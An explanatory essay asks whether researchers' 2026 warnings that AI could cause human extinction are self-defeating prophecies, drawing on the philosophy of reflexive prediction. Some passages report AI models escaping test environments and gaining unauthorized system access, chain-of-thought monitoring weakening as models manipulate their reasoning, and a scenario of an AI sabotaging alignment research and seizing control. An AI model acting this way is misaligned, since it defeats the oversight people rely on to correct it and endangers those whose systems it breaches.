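# AI extinction warnings as self-defeating prophecies

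## What AI researchers have warned of, and how a warning can change the outcome

A self-defeating prophecy is a prediction that fails, or becomes less likely, because people respond to it. For example, a health official who forecasts a severe epidemic may frighten people into staying at home, so the epidemic turns out mild. The sociologist Robert Merton and the philosopher Karl Popper both wrote about predictions that change what they predict. In recent years, some people who build or study artificial intelligence have published warnings that it could kill everyone. These warnings may be self-defeating prophecies, and many of those giving them hope that companies and governments will respond in time to make them false.

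### The warnings of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage in making a language model. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ..." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him and includes two colleagues' replies.

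One of those colleagues was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. (Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act as people intend, and by good principles.) He answered 83 minutes later, according to the time stamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He wrote that Coxon was correct and estimated the danger: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly in the next few years.

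These are three different claims. Coxon gave no probability, but reported what other people believe could happen within a little over four years at most. Hubinger gave a lower bound on his own probability for the period to September 2036. Marks widened the event to include outcomes short of extinction. Axios combined the claims in its opening line, reporting that all three men warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade", although Hubinger's period is more than twice as long as Coxon's.

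Hubinger also qualified his claim, and some headlines left the qualification out. According to a Sky News report carried by Gaydio, he called the risk from present models "low" and said he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that builds smarter versions of itself. GDN Online noted that he did not explain how people would die. Stanciuc (2026) stresses in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that the figure is a personal estimate. It does not come from a model or a data set, and Anthropic did not issue it.

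### Why some researchers expect to lose control

The essay *The Problem* defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. No such system exists yet, but the idea is decades old. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, quotes the mathematician I. J. Good's remark that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Current warnings are about that condition. Hubinger worries about superintelligence arriving through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors, and each generation does it better than the last.

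Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist published *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), one of the more technical accounts of why control might fail. It argues that developers make these systems by repeating a simple optimization step an enormous number of times, and that nobody can fully describe the resulting system's overall behavior. Training can reward good conduct in the situations the trainers thought to include, but a more capable system will meet situations increasingly unlike those, and there is no satisfactory theory of how it will act in them. Further training on very hard objectives can make matters worse, since a model may learn to distort its well-behaved reasoning until it permits whatever achieves the goal.

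Developers could tolerate some of this if they could reliably detect it. OpenAI's main way of doing so is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works towards an answer, which people and other programs can read. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that the company has to supervise, they are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. The feared case is a system with aims its makers did not intend, at a time when they are losing their ability to notice. If the system also outclassed people at hacking and deception, its makers might not be able to shut it down.

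Some evidence supports the early steps of this argument. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Pachocki says they respected a limit against tricking people but disregarded other limits, which roughly fits his account of training that carried over unevenly.

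It is much weaker evidence for the later steps. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that the labs watch their models too loosely and thinks AI-caused disasters, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, are worth debating. But he puts the probability of complete extinction so low that he does not think it worth discussing, because he expects self-improvement to be "lossy". AI is far better at mathematics and programming than at intuition or creativity, he argues, and human bottlenecks in building models will remain. Lambert and Hubinger could agree about every incident of 2026 and still disagree about extinction, because they disagree about how far self-improvement will go.

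### What the published numbers measure

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. Someone with a 10% credence in extinction thinks it about as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. Researchers informally call a person's credence in AI catastrophe their p(doom), but they disagree on what counts as doom. Some mean literal extinction, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains, and others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society.

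So a p(doom) means little unless you know which event it refers to and by what date. For example, many versions of the estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, are in circulation. The table includes three of them, from Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, from TechSpot, and from Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*. It also includes Hubinger's figure, one from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei that appears in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and two from an unnamed academic on a major lab's alignment team, whose views are summarized in AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*.

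| Who | Figure | Event | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | next decade | Axios |
| Hinton | 10–20% | human extinction | next three decades | Snoswell and colleagues |
| Hinton | 10–20% | AI takes control away from humans | "eventually" | TechSpot |
| Hinton | 20% | catastrophic harm to humanity | next 20 years | Digital Watch |
| Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given | Axios |
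| Unnamed researcher | 25% | human extinction | by 2100 | AI Impacts |
| Unnamed researcher | 85% | permanent human disempowerment | by 2100 | AI Impacts |

In the last two rows, one person with one set of beliefs gives 25% for extinction and 85% for disempowerment. Two researchers could therefore give those different numbers without disagreeing about anything. Hinton's 10–20% for extinction and his 10–20% for a loss of control are also different claims, since people might lose control and survive.

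Even when the event is fixed, estimates of its probability are not very stable. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave 5% for AI causing extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question specified humans losing control of advanced systems. Nolan (2026) cites both figures in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. The second outcome is one form of the first and so cannot be more likely, which means the wording presumably affected the answers. Hinton has said that anyone who offers such a probability is "just giving you their gut feeling", and Jason Wolfe, one of Hubinger's counterparts at OpenAI, told Hubinger in a reply that he did not know his own probability of literal extinction.

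Some warnings don't estimate how likely extinction is. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern AI, said that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, in remarks that Fortune republished in May 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). A person could agree with his threshold whether they put the chance at 2% or 60%.

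Others attach a condition. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board that same September week, wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment" he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that if this happens most people could die. This is a conditional forecast, a statement of what to expect if something else happens first. An unconditional forecast is a single probability that already accounts for every possible human response. Hubinger's sentence has no "if", so it appears unconditional, but readers cannot tell whether he accounted for the chance that governments would step in.

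The estimate a person announces can also differ from the one they believe. *The Problem* cites two remarks by Hinton. He said that if he were advising governments, he would tell them there was a 10% chance of these systems wiping out humanity in 20 years. In a question session in April 2024, he said that he actually thought the risk was "more than 50%, of the existential threat". The two estimates may be compatible, because the event and the period differ, but the phrase about advising governments suggests that he chose the first figure with an audience in mind. Coxon similarly alleged that AI executives sound more measured in the press than in private.

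Critics suspect instead that the companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful. That theory doesn't fit Coxon well. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI.

### Slowing down and stopping

The strongest response a warning could provoke is a halt, meaning an enforced international stop to the development of superintelligent AI. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as people who understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they believe that nobody else will act responsibly. A company that reasons like this will not stop alone, and neither will a country, so a halt has to be both enforced and international. According to Calcalist's *"Gambling with our lives"*, Coxon wrote that preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving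 model capabilities", which is close to a halt but would eventually end.

Most proposals from company leaders are much weaker. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on risk could keep up. The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström compared this to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the driver should stop. In a follow-up in November, Amodei offered that Anthropic would not use each model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable for 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, then changed the 50 km/h in his comparison to 85. His metaphor assumes that the precipice exists and is close, which Lambert denies. It still shows how the two policies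 differ in kind, since a slowdown gives researchers more time to try to solve alignment, while a halt prevents anyone from building the AI that the warnings describe for as long as it lasts.

### The puzzle

In the same follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He wrote that people can change the size of the risk. If he is right, any unconditional p(doom) is partly a forecast of human conduct, which depends partly on the forecasts people hear. Publishing a p(doom) can therefore change the risk it estimates, unlike predicting an eclipse, which has no effect on the eclipse.

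Coxon plainly wanted to use this loop. He closed his thread by asking other researchers whether to put their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions". In the best case, researchers and officials come to believe the warning and, just as important, come to believe that their rivals believe it. They can then agree on and enforce a halt that had looked impossible. Nobody builds superintelligence, so nobody dies of it. The warning has then prevented the event it predicted, and the more effective it was, the more mistaken it may look to someone reading it in 2040.

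A prediction of extinction can also be self-fulfilling, meaning that it comes true, or becomes more likely, because people respond to it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) described the belief that AI doom is inevitable as self-fulfilling. People who think that nothing can help have little reason to try. A warning may also fail to restrain anyone, including the person who gives it. In Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, complains that Anthropic's executives talk publicly of extinction while the company races toward the self-improvement they warn about.

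Three questions follow.

1. **Coherence.** Can someone sincerely state a probability of catastrophe while publishing it in order to bring that probability down? The announced number ought to allow for the effect of announcing it, and it is not obvious that a number which does so always exists.
2. **Effect.** Have warnings about AI in fact made people act in ways that lower the risk, or have they changed nothing, or sped up the race?
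3. **Scoring.** How should anyone grade such a forecast afterward? If Hubinger's event happens, there will be nobody left to do the grading. If September 2036 arrives and people are still here, that is compatible with a warning that worked, with one that was wrong from the start, and with a sound estimate followed by good luck, since a forecast of just over 10% leaves nearly 90% for survival.

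## What makes a prophecy self-defeating

Robert Merton's 1936 paper *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* includes a short passage on predictions that undo themselves. His example was Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would gather in fewer and fewer hands while the masses grew poorer. Nineteenth-century socialists preached this message to workers, who came to see how weak they were when bargaining alone with an employer and formed unions to bargain together. Merton thought this slowed the impoverishment Marx had predicted, and may even have stopped it.

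Twelve years later, *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton 1948) dealt mostly with the opposite case. Merton imagines a sound bank in 1932 that collapses because its depositors hear a rumor that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. He discusses self-defeating predictions only in a footnote, where he calls them "suicidal prophecies", a phrase already current in the nineteenth century. Such a prophecy makes people act so differently from how they would have acted without it that it "fails to be borne out". Most of the later argument among philosophers is about this comparison, because nobody can observe what people would have done without the prophecy.

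The logician John Venn saw this difficulty long before Merton. In *Statistics as Applied to Human Action*, he noted that an astronomical almanac has no effect on the planets, but a published prediction about people gives them a new motive. His example was the biblical prophet Jonah, who announces that Nineveh will fall. The people repent, and the city survives. Venn stressed that the trouble comes from announcing what will happen, not from foreseeing it. Jonah could have known that the people would repent, and even told a friend, without changing the outcome. But if he had publicly announced their escape, they might never have repented, and then they would not have escaped. Venn thought that Jonah's only safe option was a hypothetical statement that covered both alternatives.

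In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the Oedipus effect, whether the prediction helps to cause the event or to prevent it. The name suits only predictions that help to cause the event. In the Greek myth, an oracle foretells that Oedipus will kill his father and marry his mother, and the attempt to escape the prophecy leads him to do both. Popper also gave an example of a self-defeating prediction, in which an expert predicts that share prices will rise for three days and then fall, so investors sell on the third day and prices drop a day early.

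Popper's neutral term is useful because one theory can have both self-defeating and self-fulfilling effects. Merton used Marx as an example of a self-defeating prediction. But Marx also predicted revolution, and Biggs (2011) observes in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* that if enough people believe the theory, they could start a revolution. So it would be a mistake to ask whether Marxism as a whole is self-defeating or self-fulfilling, and the same is true of "AI doom". A warning could move one government to seek a halt and persuade another that it must win the race.

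### Buck and the world nobody sees

Philosophers of science took up the subject in the 1960s. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, takes their standard example from a 1963 paper by Roger Buck. An agricultural economist forecasts an oversupply of wheat and a sharp drop in its price. Growers believe the forecast, and so many of them switch land to other uses that the oversupply never occurs and the price may even rise a little.

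Buck called such predictions "reflexive", a term that covers both the self-defeating and the self-fulfilling kind. He gave four conditions, all of which a prediction has to meet:

1. It would have had the opposite truth-value if its publicity had been different, for example if the economist had kept it private.
2. That publicity was causally necessary for the people involved to hold the beliefs that moved them.
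3. People believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so if they had heard it.
4. Something about its publicity or the consequences was abnormal, or at least unexpected, to the predictor or to someone else considering the case.

The first condition compares the actual world with an imaginary one because, Buck reasoned, a prediction about one particular harvest cannot be true in March and false in September. When people say a forecast "became" false, they must mean that it would have been true if things had gone differently.

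Buck and the other philosophers whose definitions follow were not writing about AI. This report applies their work to extinction warnings, and they are not responsible for the results. As a test case, suppose that Hubinger's "more than 10%" warning helps to bring about a halt, and that humanity still exists in September 2036.

Buck's first condition requires us to know whether everybody would have died if Hubinger had said nothing. An economist who wants to know what would have happened without a wheat forecast can look at other harvests, or at regions where growers never saw the forecast. In a few fields, researchers can run experiments. Biggs explains that they can measure how far a patient's belief in a painkiller relieves pain by convincing one randomly chosen group that an inert injection is morphine and leaving a second group untreated. Nobody can make such a comparison for AI extinction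 warnings, because there is no second Earth where the AI researchers kept quiet.

Someone who puts the risk of extinction without a response at only a little above 10% thinks that people would probably have survived anyway. On that view, the claim "AI will kill everyone by 2036" was probably going to be false whether or not anyone published it, so it probably fails Buck's first condition. This seems like the wrong verdict on a warning that may have removed most of a 10% risk of extinction.

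The second condition raises a different problem because Jacob Coxon had already posted a warning before Hubinger, and Samuel Marks posted another. If the three warnings together moved governments to act, but any two would have been enough, then no single warning was causally necessary, and none counts as reflexive. The sensible fix is to treat the public warnings as a group and ask what would have happened without any of them.

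Buck's fourth condition gives an odd result here too. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum (1963), in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"*, called the underlying distinction between normal and abnormal conditions "perceptive and sound". People who publish AI warnings hope for a response, so getting one would not astonish them. But an enforced international halt would surprise almost everyone else, which is enough to meet Buck's condition. If governments routinely halted dangerous technologies when researchers asked them to, an identical warning with identical effects would no longer meet it, so a definition for judging AI warnings can leave the condition out.

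The remaining question is whether a self-defeating prophecy must work through belief. Grünbaum had earlier proposed a case without belief, in which a computer predicts that a missile will miss its target, sends it new instructions, and so makes it hit. He asked how this differed in principle from the wheat forecast. Buck replied that the missile obeys an order, while growers act on a belief. During a halt, many AI engineers would resemble the missile, because they would stop work to comply with the law, whatever they thought about extinction. The officials behind the law would still have to believe something, though not necessarily that extinction is coming.

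### Romanos and Kopec on what publication changes

George Romanos proposed a simpler definition in 1973, under which a prediction is reflexive if its "formulation/dissemination style" helps cause the prediction to turn out true or false. Formulation means how the prediction is worded, including the language it is in. Dissemination means how it spreads, whether by word of mouth, in a journal or on television. The definition doesn't require anyone to believe the prediction.

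The attention to style fits the AI case well, because the same 10% estimate could have quite different effects in a technical appendix and in a public reply to a colleague's resignation. A reader who saw only a headline without Hubinger's qualification about present models might want a different policy from one who saw the whole statement.

Harel objects that Romanos's definition is too broad. Suppose a scholar predicts how many papers the open journals in some field will publish, and the number would have been exactly right if the scholar had not published the prediction in one of those journals. Publishing the prediction made it false by adding one paper to the total, even though nobody responded to it.

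An AI warning could have a side effect of this sort. Investors might hear a company's own staff call its technology powerful enough to kill everyone, disregard the danger, and buy shares because the technology sounds powerful. If their money speeds up the development of superintelligence, the warning has raised the risk without persuading them that it exists. By Romanos's definition, the warning would be self-fulfilling if that extra speed made the difference between survival and extinction. Harel would exclude it, because the investors didn't act on a belief in the prediction. Romanos's definition is more useful to somebody deciding whether to publish, who should care about every effect of publishing. But to find out whether warnings work as intended, we need Harel's distinction between people who took the warning seriously and people who took it as an advertisement.

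Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, argues that Romanos's account is also too strict, because it treats a prediction as reflexive only if publishing it is sufficient to settle the outcome. Kopec's counterexample is an election between Smith and Jones. Smith leads by nine votes among voters who have made up their minds, and ten more voters will each toss a coin. Jones wins only if all ten coins favor Jones, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. An analyst then predicts on television that Jones will win, which prompts 18 people who had not planned to vote to turn out for Jones. Jones now leads by nine, and Smith needs all ten coins to win. The broadcast has raised Jones's chance of winning from under 0.1% to over 99.9%, but it has not guaranteed the win, so on Romanos's account the prediction isn't reflexive.

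To deal with this, Kopec distinguishes two grades of reflexivity. A prediction is *strongly* reflexive if publishing it is enough to change whether it comes true. It is *weakly* reflexive if publishing it changes the probability of the predicted event. If publication lowers that probability, Kopec calls the prediction weakly "self-frustrating", which means self-defeating. The label "weak" is slightly misleading because it covers everything from a negligible change in probability to the near-reversal in the election.

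This suits the AI warnings much better than an all-or-nothing test does. If warnings cut the chance of extinction from 15% to 5%, they have had an enormous effect, even though survival was always the likelier outcome. The idea also fits how such a warning would persuade people. A minister who hears "more than 10%" can favor a halt without concluding that everyone is going to die, because even a 10% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths.

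Kopec defines a prediction as a claim that something will happen, and notes that "there is a 90% chance X will win the election" is strictly a statement about chances, which would need separate treatment. Hubinger's sentence is also a statement about chances, so a warning like it can defeat itself in two senses, by making extinction less likely and by making its own figure wrong. The first can happen without the second. Suppose the risk would have been 20% without the warning, and people's response lowers it to 12%. Extinction is less likely, but "more than 10%" is still correct. If the response lowers the risk to 5% instead, the published figure is wrong as well.

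The first sense matters more for AI warnings, because nobody hoping for a halt cares much whether their estimate is still accurate after one. So the most useful definition combines the change in probability from Kopec with the human response from Buck. A warning is self-defeating if people's response to it makes the predicted event less likely than it would have been without the warning. The people responding only have to take the risk seriously.

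This definition is no easier to verify than Buck's, and in one respect it is harder. Even if we could see that everyone survived in a world without warnings, we wouldn't know whether the risk of extinction there had been 1% or 60%.

### Harel's comparison over time

Harel wants to get rid of the imaginary world altogether. If scientists can never observe what would have happened without a prediction, then a definition that depends on it is of little use to them. Buck had argued that one prediction cannot be true at one time and false at another. Harel accepts this but points out that a *theory* can yield a true prediction about Sunday and a false one about Monday. The thing to examine is therefore a theory's record before and after people come to believe it. Harel calls the phenomenon "self-defeating reactivity", and it also has four conditions:

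1. The theory's earlier predictions were true, and a later prediction of the same quantity was false.
2. By the later time, a group of agents believed the prediction.
3. That belief explains how they reacted.
4. Their reaction was enough to make the prediction false.

In Harel's version of the wheat story, an economist first tests a theory of wheat prices privately, and its predictions are correct. After the economist publishes it, growers use the theory to predict that the price will fall, so they plant less. Wheat runs short and the price rises above the forecast. The private test matters because if the theory had already been failing, its failure after publication would give no reason to think the growers' response was the cause.

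Harel also applies the idea outside the social sciences, using the snow leopard as a real example. From the late 1970s into the early 1990s, many scientists expected the species to go extinct soon. Governments and other organizations began working to conserve it, the population stabilized, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature removed the species from its "endangered" category. Harel calls this a clear case of self-defeating reactivity.

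Even by Harel's own standard, it is unclear whether the predictions about snow leopards were self-defeating or just wrong. Harel distinguishes a self-defeating theory from a bad one by its run of earlier successes, but does not name any earlier predictions about snow leopards that had come true. Harel also does not consider whether the scientists of the 1980s had simply been too pessimistic. Conservation may well have saved the species, but to tell, we would want to know how the leopards would have fared without it, and Harel set out to avoid that sort of comparison.

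An extinction warning is harder to test because human extinction has never happened and can happen only once. A theory that predicted each year that humanity would survive would have been right every time so far, but almost any theory would have made the same prediction, so this record is worthless as a check.

Another of Harel's examples also concerns a catastrophe that happens once, but it does not seem to rescue the case. A physicist predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days, and correctly says that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer who believes the prediction invents one that can. (Merton thought that predictions change events only in human affairs, and offered Halley's comet as the contrast. The asteroid example shows that this depends on whether people can reach the thing being predicted.) The physicist can predict the impact even if no such asteroid has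 ever struck before, because astronomers have measured this one's motion on every previous night and the same physics covers the last stretch of its path.

AI researchers might build a similar record by predicting something that comes in degrees and that they can measure repeatedly, such as how often models break out of test environments or conceal what they are doing. A theory that predicted those figures correctly for several years would deserve more trust. But going from those figures to extinction is a much larger step than predicting the last stretch of an asteroid's path. Someone with Nathan Lambert's view of self-improvement could accept a perfect record of predicting escapes and still object that it concerns a different quantity, and Harel's first condition would support that objection.

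The requirement that people believe the prediction adds another difficulty. If the prediction is that AI will kill everyone, most of the people who respond to a 10% warning do not believe it. If the prediction is that the chance exceeds 10%, they may well believe it, but neither survival nor extinction would show whether it was true. Harel mentions in a footnote that a probabilistic version could capture a weaker kind of reactivity, but does not pursue it. Such a version would need a measured probability both before and after people came to believe the theory. Weather forecasters can get that from thousands of days with and without rain, but there is no comparable record for human extinction.

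Harel's definition is the right one for an economist with a long series of prices, but it is nearly useless for Hubinger's warning. AI warnings may still have an effect, but anyone who wants to credit one with preventing extinction has to go back to asking what would have happened without it, and answer with arguments about causes instead of a track record.

### Other reasons why a catastrophe might not come

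The table lists four ways everyone might still be alive in 2036, with invented figures for the risk of extinction. In the last, people face the full risk and survive by luck. The right-hand column gives the later risk if nobody had published a warning.

| Case | Risk when the warning appears | Later risk | Later risk without any warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warning defeats itself | 20% | 2% | 20% |
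| The warning was false from the start | close to 0% | close to 0% | close to 0% |
| Something unrelated removes the danger | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| People ignore the warning | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A serious risk can become a small one because people heeded a warning or for unrelated reasons. Only in the first case would the risk have stayed serious without the warning. Merton's account of Marx does not rule out the second. Unions may have held off the misery Marx predicted, but rising productivity could have raised wages without them. Likewise, a drought could remove a predicted oversupply of wheat whether or not growers had read the forecast. With AI, companies might solve the alignment problem because customers will not pay for systems that disobey them, or a war might destroy the factories that make advanced chips.

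People can also act on a false warning. Suppose Lambert is right about the limits of self-improvement, and governments enforce a halt anyway. The warning would have changed behavior widely, and the halt would seem to have averted a disaster, but the risk would have been close to zero with or without it. Kopec similarly argues that a prediction did not fulfill itself if the event would have happened anyway, even if publishing the prediction would have been sufficient to cause it. A warning is therefore self-defeating only if the danger was real and people reduced it by acting on the warning.

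A warning that is ignored at first can take effect later. Harel criticizes Buck for treating publication as the decisive event, because a prediction can be public for years before the relevant people believe it, and they may change their minds without anyone publishing anything new. A government might ignore the warnings of 2026, then return to them after a serious AI accident in 2029 and agree to a halt. The accident would be part of the cause, perhaps the larger part. The warnings would still have been partly self-defeating if, without them, officials would have treated the accident as an ordinary software failure.

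## Which extinction forecasts a halt could make false

A warning that AI may kill everyone can be one of four kinds of statement, and a successful halt would not affect all four the same way.

| Kind of statement | Example | If a halt happens and everyone lives |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional forecast | AI will kill everyone by 2036 | The forecast was false |
| Conditional forecast | If anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, everyone will die | Nobody has tested it |
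| Forecast on present policy | If governments carry on as they are, AI will kill everyone by 2036 | Nobody has tested it |
| Scenario | Here is one way AI could kill everyone by 2036 | Events took another course, which the author allowed for |

A forecast that assumes present policy continues is also conditional, but on politics instead of engineering. People often leave that condition unstated, so their forecast looks unconditional. For example, an essay in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) says extinction could be "more likely than not" and calls for an international ban. As with Evan Hubinger's figure, a reader cannot tell whether the estimate already accounts for the chance of a ban.

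### What a halt leaves untested

A halt that lasts until 2036 would make "AI will kill everyone by 2036" false. But a halt can't make "if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die" false, because that would require somebody to build it and people to survive.

In the simplest textbook logic, an "if" sentence counts as true whenever its condition is false. A halt would therefore make it true that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die, but also that if anyone builds it, everyone will live to 200. It is better to treat the warning as neither right nor wrong after a halt, like a bet on a horse that doesn't run, where the bookmaker returns the stake.

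Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a probability, so a halt would not by itself prove it wrong. If he had already accounted for the chance that governments would intervene, his estimate could have been sound in September 2026 even if a halt later brought the risk close to zero.

Conditional and unconditional forecasts are related by multiplication. If we ignore AI disasters that don't involve superintelligence, then:

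chance of extinction = chance that someone builds superintelligence × chance that everyone dies if they do

Suppose there is an 80% chance that someone builds superintelligent AI, and a 95% chance that everyone dies if they do. The chance of extinction from it is then 76%. If a warning leads governments to attempt a halt that cuts the chance of anyone building it to 10%, the chance of extinction falls to 9.5%. The warning has made the 76% forecast false, but it has not changed the 95% conditional forecast that justified the halt.

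One person could reach a p(doom) of 9.5% by thinking that superintelligence is 10% likely to arrive and 95% likely to kill everyone if it arrives. Someone else could reach the same figure by thinking that it is 95% likely to arrive and 10% likely to kill everyone if it does. The first person expects a halt, while the second expects superintelligence to turn out fine.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares claim

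The best-known conditional warning is the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment nonprofit. Lawfare quotes their full, narrower claim that everyone will die if any group builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and "based on anything remotely like the present understanding of AI".

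These qualifications matter if people respond with something other than a permanent halt. Suppose the book frightens researchers into spending thirty years on alignment, and they invent methods quite unlike today's and build a superintelligence that leaves everyone alive. The book would then have helped make its own title false. But the full claim would still be untested, because nobody would have built superintelligence with current techniques.

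Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone. People could make this claim false only by taking precautions that let them survive such a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think no such precautions exist, because a superintelligence that tried to kill us would succeed. As they understand it, then, their central claim is not a self-defeating prophecy, and the halt they want would leave it untested.

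Yudkowsky and Soares write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the situation "is not hopeless" and that people can still prevent superintelligence, as Ethics Unwrapped reports. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, cites nuclear weapons as a precedent, since many experts after the Second World War predicted a large-scale nuclear war that has not happened. But they do not promise that a ban will happen. Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that someone has to describe the danger and "then see how the world responds".

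At other times Yudkowsky and Soares have also predicted how the world will respond. In 2022 Yudkowsky called survival "unattainable", according to Lawfare, which ruled out a halt that would prevent extinction. Soares told The Spectator that his best guess was that a person born today is more likely to die by AI than to graduate from high school. If nine in ten children would graduate in a world without dangerous AI, his guess implies at least a 47% chance of dying by AI. The figure can be below 50% because anyone AI kills in childhood also fails to graduate. His forecast is unconditional, so a halt could make it false.

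A reader who accepts the book's argument and assumes that nobody will stop the companies will also arrive at an unconditional forecast, that everyone is going to die. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another page on the authors' site, discourages this reading. It compares the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. If the friend puts the vial down, nobody accuses the person who shouted of a failed prediction.

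### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three colleagues published in 2025, is partly a scenario and partly a forecast. They call it "one of many possible futures", but also write that their goal is "predictive accuracy".

In the story, AI systems come close to automating all coding by early 2027, and China steals the leading American company's model. The company then sees signs that its AI is trying to sabotage alignment research. Someone quits and leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the committee votes to race, and the AI builds successors that share its goals. By 2030 it effectively controls everything, and it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the committee votes to slow down, the company takes a few months to switch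 to a safer way of developing AI, and its later systems turn out to be aligned.

The company builds superintelligence in both endings, so neither contains a halt. Lifland said in episode 50 of the AXRP podcast, released in 2026, that the team wanted to show what success might look like and which decisions would lead to it. They tried to write a version with a much longer slowdown, in case a few months was not enough to solve alignment, but couldn't make the international politics realistic. They also worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were.

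AI 2027 treats its race ending as more likely than its slowdown ending, but this is not quite a forecast that everyone will die. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50%, because keeping them alive would take very little of its resources. The race could therefore be the more likely ending even if extinction is unlikely. For example, if the race had a 70% chance of happening and then a 45% chance of killing everyone, extinction by this route would be about 32% likely.

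The date in the title of *AI 2027* causes a similar confusion. The authors regarded 2027 as one of the most likely single years for AI to automate nearly all human work, but they could still think it would probably happen later. At publication, Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI, the date by which he gave it an even chance of arriving, was already 2028, and it had moved to about 2030 by the time of Lifland's interview. A MIRI researcher, writing in a personal capacity in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, predicted that people would look back on the scenario and call it too fast. The researcher considered the race ending the only realistic one and the slowdown an "exercise in hope".

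Failure to reach superintelligence by the end of 2027 would count against the authors' view of AI if the technology had proved harder than they expected, but not if governments had stopped the companies. A government halt would show that the authors had underestimated governments.

In 2026 the same team published a recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, separate from its forecast. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the plan depicts a verified deal between the US and China under which superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade of work on alignment. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the team wants many companies to scale up slowly and openly instead of racing in secret. If superintelligence arrives in 2029, governments will not have followed the plan, but that will not make it a false prediction.

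### The epidemic that nobody let happen

Epidemiologists have already had the kind of argument that would follow a successful halt. In *Report 9*, published on March 16, 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues estimated how many people Covid-19 would kill in Great Britain and the United States under different policies. They simulated its spread through households, schools, workplaces and the wider community, and assumed that each case would at first infect 2.4 other people. With no response, 81% of the population would catch the virus, and about 0.9% of those infected would die. In Great Britain, which had roughly 65 million people, that comes to about 474,000 deaths, close to the 510,000 from the full simulation.

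The forecast of 510,000 deaths was conditional on what the researchers called the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". The British government already had a policy of slowing the epidemic without stopping it. *Covid-19* (Mahase, 2020) reports that the government changed this policy after the modelling suggested that keeping it would still lead to 260,000 deaths.

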